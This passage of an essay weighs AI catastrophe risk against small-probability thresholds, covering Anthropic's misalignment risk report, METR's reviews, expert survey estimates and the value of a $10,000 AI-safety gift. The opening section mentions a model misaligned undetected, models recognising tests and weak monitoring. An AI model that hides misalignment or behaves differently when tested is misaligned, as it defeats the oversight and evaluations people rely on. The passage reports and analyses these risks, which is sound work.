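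The report covers three dangers: misalignment, AI systems that automate AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic set out a formal argument only for misalignment. Part of that argument covers the possibility that a model is severely misaligned in nearly all situations and nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers this "very unlikely" and thinks that if it were true, its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

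We can see how far such phrases are from one in a million by putting numbers on them. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. (Anthropic did not give these figures.) The chance that a model is misaligned in this way and that the safeguards would fail is then

0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%

The risk of catastrophe would be below one in a million only if the chance that such a model would attempt to cause one were below one in 8,000. That may be true of a model that is too weak to try, but that claim would need a separate argument.

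Testing can't easily show that a model's failure rate is very low. As with medical treatments, ruling out a one-in-a-million rate would take about three million tests, all without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Even a low failure rate per use is not very reassuring for a model that people use constantly, just as it isn't for the components in Parfit's reactors.

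METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

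The review had limits because the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, however. In November, METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Capability thresholds may be easier to apply than risk thresholds, but experts can evidently disagree about them too.

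A developer can now persuade careful outsiders that the risk from its models is low, but it can't show that the risk is negligible by any numerical standard that regulators use elsewhere. A reassurance based on a model's limited abilities also no longer holds when the next model is more capable.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic has been negligent. Under the Hand formula, a developer may run a risk that is far from negligible if no worthwhile precaution would reduce it, and a developer may be careless if it leaves even a tiny risk that it could have removed at no cost. An overall rating of "low" describes the probability of a catastrophe, but the formula depends on how much difference each further precaution would make. METR's finding about monitoring is more useful here. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker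 than the public evidence suggested. Better monitoring is a specific precaution, so a company or a court can at least try to compare its cost with the danger it would remove.

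## Whether small reductions in the risk of AI catastrophe count

A developer deciding whether to monitor its models more closely controls the systems that might cause a catastrophe, but most other people control very little. They can donate to safety research, work on it themselves or vote for someone who promises to regulate AI, but their choice will almost certainly not determine whether a catastrophe happens.

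The simple probability of an AI catastrophe can be much larger than the incremental probability, the amount by which a donation reduces it. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and a donation lowers it to 19.9999999%, the difference is one in a billion. A high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't show that anyone's donation does much good. The estimate matters mainly as an upper limit on how much risk anyone can remove.

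### What experts and forecasters estimate

One widely quoted estimate of the risk is 5%, from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The question set no deadline. Researchers who saw slightly different wordings gave medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025).

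The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer estimates, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from LEAP, the institute's standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). An earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts, among them 63 computer scientists and 60 economists. In the 2026 round, the panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both intellectual and physical work.

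On the forecasting website Metaculus, the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. AI accounted for about three of those percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters.

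| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% |
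| Concerned group in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |

These groups estimated the risk of different outcomes. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would meet the LEAP panel's definition but not the one Metaculus users were given. The AI researchers' definition includes a future in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines, which the LEAP panel's excludes. Still, every estimate in the table is above one in 1,000.

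Individual researchers disagree even more. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years, according to a BBC report quoted by Slashdot (*Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). Other warnings are too vague to use in a calculation. For example, Paul Christiano reportedly sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). More than half of the AI researchers in one survey want to slow or stop frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026,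 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), but someone could want that whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

People who seek out discussions of AI risk tend to give high estimates. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% in answer to nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another forecasting survey, of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom saw a more than 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The respondents' median forecasts of AI's scores on research benchmarks were mostly accurate, but that is only weak evidence that they are right about extinction.

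AI Impacts tried to avoid this bias by writing to about 20,000 researchers without mentioning risk in the invitation, and about 15% took part. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to respond. It also means many respondents were guessing about something they had barely considered, which fits Field's finding that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

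### The case for much lower figures

People are bad at distinguishing small probabilities from tiny ones. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The examples may have lowered the answers, and a percentage scale may raise them because few people think of writing 0.00001%. Some of the AI researchers who wrote 5% may also have meant "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", though they are presumably better with numbers than the public.

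Another reason to expect a lower figure is that people may act in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts LeCun's estimate below 0.01%, under the heading "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The LEAP superforecasters considered such smaller disasters likely, giving a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% among the experts.

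The sceptics deserve some weight because superforecasters have measured track records, though only on questions that could be settled within a few years. But someone who finds the sceptics convincing should still not simply adopt their figure. If she is 90% confident that the risk is practically zero and gives a 10% chance that the researchers' 5% is right, her own estimate should be 0.5%. For the same reason, someone who thinks each of the 1,321 researchers is equally likely to have the right probability should use their mean of 16.2%, not their median.

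### A billion dollars and a $10,000 share

Kosonen calculates how much difference one donor could make. Her calculation starts from a deliberately low estimate, a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and assumes that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove 1% of that risk. The whole programme then lowers the probability of catastrophe by

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

A donor who gives $10,000 provides a hundred-thousandth of the money. If she also achieves a hundred-thousandth of the result, she lowers the probability by

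0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion

If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the researchers' median estimate, instead of 0.1%, both reductions are fifty times larger. The programme lowers the probability by 1 in 2,000, and the gift lowers it by 1 in 200 million.

The next table compares these probabilities with Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, which they based on the daily risk of death, and with the one-in-a-million level that regulators use for cancer risk.

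| What the threshold applies to | Probability | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If the risk is 0.1%** | | | | |
| The risk itself | 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The $1 billion programme | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| The $10,000 gift | 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| **If the risk is 5%** | | | | |
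| The risk itself | 1 in 20 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The $1 billion programme | 1 in 2,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The $10,000 gift | 1 in 200 million | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

On both estimates, the risk is above all three thresholds and the reduction in risk from the gift is below all of them. Raising the risk fiftyfold changes only whether the programme meets Buffon's threshold. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is and accept the same threshold can still disagree about whether the gift is worth considering, because one applies the threshold to the risk and the other to the reduction.

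If the threshold applies to each gift, which seems natural because the gift is all that the donor controls, the verdict depends on how people divide up their giving. Suppose the risk is 5% and a gift must reach $2 million to lower that risk by one in a million. Under a one-in-a-million threshold, a rich donor's $2 million gift would count, but gifts of $10,000 each from 200 people would not, even though the same researchers would receive the same amount. Adding up a donor's own gifts doesn't help much, since someone who gave $10,000 a year for forty years would lower the risk by only one in 5 million.

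Applying the threshold to the whole programme avoids this, and it fits the view that the asteroid operators should consider what they can achieve together. But the $1 billion figure is arbitrary. If the risk is 0.1% and returns are constant, a $50 million programme would fall below a one-in-a-million threshold, while a $10 billion programme would reach even Buffon's.

The risk itself can also fall below a threshold if someone divides it finely enough, as the risk from Doris's missile did. Kosonen points out that one could treat extinction in each hour as a separate outcome. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 18 million per hour, which is low enough to ignore under all three thresholds.

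Kosonen also considers the rule that trims off the best and worst outcomes. This rule removes only outcomes at the extremes, so it can keep an improbable extinction. If the future has a reasonable chance of being even worse than extinction, because it contains so much suffering, and a reasonable chance of being better, then extinction lies somewhere in the middle. The rule therefore counts extinction at its ordinary weight, and it counts the gift too, however small a difference the gift makes. A defender of thresholds could instead trim the largest *differences* between giving and doing nothing. That version would ignore the gift, but Kosonen argues that it would lead donors into the same joint failure as the asteroid operators.

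Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion is low enough to include the gift, but it would still exclude a $10,000 gift to asteroid detection, which Kosonen estimates would lower the chance of extinction by one in 33 quadrillion.

### Engines, ballots and seat belts

Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place when a risk is one in a million or higher, because people routinely guard against such risks and think it prudent. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise landing with a failed engine, and before each flight they hold a briefing on what to do if one fails during take-off. Skipping one briefing would probably add far less than one in a million to the chance of a crash. Astronomers also search for huge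 asteroids, though Lewis puts the chance that a "planet killer" hits the Earth at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

These practices show what people consider reasonable, but people could be wrong. Lewis accepts that airlines may spend too much on safety. If they do, he says, that is because the costs exceed the benefits, and we don't need a rule against small probabilities to explain the mistake.

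Lewis's examples defend the $1 billion programme more clearly than the $10,000 gift. He thinks that a probability of one in 10 billion may well be small enough to raise worries about Pascal's mugging, and the gift makes a difference of that size if the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. In response, he suggests that a small probability should count if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the actions involved. For instance, he estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who did this once a day for sixty years would have about a 16% chance of being hurt. The gift passes this test because it belongs to a programme that does. However, the test would exclude very little, since most small contributions belong to some larger effort.

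Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that dismisses work on extinction risks without also dismissing ordinary behaviour such as wearing a seat belt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. He thinks it would be naive to insist that preventing extinction must come before everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion, and equally naive to call people who work on extinction risks victims of Pascal's mugging.

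*Some thoughts on fanaticism* estimates that a driver's risk of death is about 2 in a billion per mile. If a seat belt halves that risk, wearing one for a five-mile drive has a 1 in 200 million chance of preventing the driver's death. That is also the difference the $10,000 gift makes if the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, the gift makes as much difference as wearing a seat belt for a tenth of a mile.

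One rather narrow view does separate seat belts and voting from the $1 billion programme, by applying Buffon's threshold to what everyone does together. Drivers who wear belts are together certain to prevent some deaths, because they have many thousands of separate accidents, and a candidate's supporters can together decide an election. But an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and if the risk is 0.1%, the programme has only a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing it, which is below the threshold. If the risk is 5%, the programme's chance is above the threshold, so even someone who holds this view has to argue about how dangerous AI is.

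### Cost and evidence

Critics of AI safety work often combine the objection that its chance of success is tiny with objections about its cost, the quality of the estimates or the value of the future. A thought experiment can separate these objections. Suppose the free button outside the flooding room instead lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion, and everyone agreed on this figure. Someone who thinks people should ignore probabilities this small would see no reason to press it. Anyone who would press it but would not give $10,000 to AI safety must object to something other than the small probability.

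One such objection is that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas $10,000 is a lot of money. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone has a *duty* to make the gift. Suppose again that nobody has to sacrifice more than $1 million, even to save the world with certainty. If people owe only this limit multiplied by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe, and the risk is 5%, the donor owes half a cent. She would owe more if a larger gift reduced the risk further, but a gift of any size would still be two million times what she owed. If people instead owe the smaller of the limit and the expected value of the lives they save, she has to give the $10,000, and probably has to keep giving until she reaches the limit. Many people will find this too demanding, but they are objecting to the size of the sacrifice, and the same objection would apply if the rescue were certain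 to succeed.

The money might also do more good elsewhere. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Someone could raise this objection about attention even if the chance of success were high.

A seat belt also protects a particular person, while nobody can name anyone whom the donation would save. Nobody can name the child who will avoid malaria because of a particular bed net either, yet most people think nets are an excellent way to save lives. Whether a victim is identifiable is also separate from how likely a rescue is to succeed, since the stranger in the flooding room was identifiable but the rescue would almost certainly have failed. Curran's objection is different because it compares each person's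 small reduction in risk with a dying patient's much stronger claim.

The objection that the estimates are guesses is more serious. AI Impacts agrees that its respondents' forecasts are not very reliable, but replies that every policy on AI depends on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. This is a reasonable defence of the 5% estimate, but it doesn't support the assumption that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. Kosonen takes that assumption from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who simply consider it plausible.

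Doubts about this assumption should lower the estimate, but they don't require treating it as zero. If there is a 90% chance that the money achieves nothing, the expected reduction in risk falls to a tenth of the original estimate. It falls further if the money could do harm, perhaps by helping companies build more capable systems sooner. A vote is likewise worth less if the voter may have picked the worse candidate. A threshold doesn't help a donor who is unsure about these numbers, because she needs the same numbers to tell whether the threshold excludes her gift.

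### How much future there is to lose

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that people often exaggerate what is at stake. The argument does not rely on a probability threshold, and the paper lists opposition to low-probability gambles as a separate way to resist the case for work on existential risk.

One calculation Thorstad criticizes is by Nick Bostrom, who imagines that the Earth supports a billion people for another billion years. That is 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, so lowering the probability of extinction by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives on average. Thorstad objects that the calculation assumes that preventing a catastrophe now also prevents all the later ones. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction down to about two in a million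 per century. Yet many people who think reducing this risk is urgent put it at 15% to 20% for this century alone.

We can see how much this matters with a simple model. Suppose that humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in every century and that each century it survives contains *v* lives. If humanity survives this century, the expected number of lives, counting this century's, is

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

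If humanity faces a one-in-six risk of catastrophe every century, surviving this century is worth only six centuries of human life, rather than the 10 million in Bostrom's example. A higher risk shortens the expected future, so general pessimism about humanity's prospects weakens the case for preventing any one catastrophe.

Kosonen assumes a population of 11 billion and a lifespan of 80 years, which makes *v* about 13.75 billion. The table shows the model applied to the $10,000 gift.

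| Assumption about the future | Lives saved on average, if the AI risk is 0.1% | Lives saved on average, if the AI risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 billion people for a billion years, with no later catastrophe | 14 million | 690 million |
| 11 billion people, with a one-in-six risk of extinction every century | 8 | 410 |
| 1 billion people, with a one-in-six risk of extinction every century | 0.75 | 38 |

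Kosonen estimates that $10,000 spent on malaria nets saves about 2.5 lives. Accounting for later catastrophes removes more than 99.9999% of the gift's value in the 0.1% case, but the gift still saves about three times as many lives as the nets. If the population also shrinks to a billion, the gift saves fewer lives than the nets, and Thorstad says standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below that. If the AI risk is 5%, the gift saves more lives than the nets in every row.

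Thorstad's worked example is a $250 billion programme against biological threats. On the estimate of the danger most favourable to the programme, it originally seemed to cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. The cost rises to $250 if the risk of extinction is 20% per century and the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century. The best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved.

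The case for preventing extinction becomes stronger again if humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. In the simple model, surviving this century would be worth a thousand centuries if the later risk fell to one in 1,000. Thorstad has argued elsewhere that such a fall is unlikely. This disagreement greatly affects the value of the gift but not its probability of success, so it is not a reason to adopt a threshold.

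### Counting only people now alive

The figures in the last table treat a person who never comes into existence as a life lost. Many people reject this, and think that duties of rescue and care are owed only to people who exist or will exist anyway. The simplest way to allow for their view is to count only the 8.2 billion people alive today. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, the $10,000 gift saves

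8,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 0.82 lives

on average if the risk is 0.1%, and

8,200,000,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 41 lives

if the risk is 5%. The nets save more people in the first case and far fewer in the second. The gift and the nets save the same number when the risk is about 0.3%, a figure that lies between the sceptics' 0.12% and the researchers' 5%.

This break-even point is probably too low. If the catastrophe came in 2090, most people now alive would already have died of something else. And malaria kills mainly young children, who have more years to lose than the average person. If only half of today's population were still alive by then, and each lost half as many years as a child who dies of malaria, the break-even point would be a risk of about 1.2%. A less deadly catastrophe would raise it too. The LEAP experts' 10% estimate for rapid progress covers any AI-related catastrophe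 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If the catastrophe killed just a tenth, the gift would save about eight lives on average under that estimate, and 1.6 under their 2% estimate for slow progress.

A donor who cares only about people now alive can reasonably prefer AI safety if she accepts the researchers' median, and bed nets if she accepts the sceptics' figure. Kosonen similarly says that reducing the risk of extinction could be the right choice even if the far future is not overwhelmingly important. The small chance does not give even the sceptical donor a reason to keep her money, because at the sceptics' 0.12% the gift saves about one life on average, and at Adler's $6 million a life that is worth nearly 600 times her gift.
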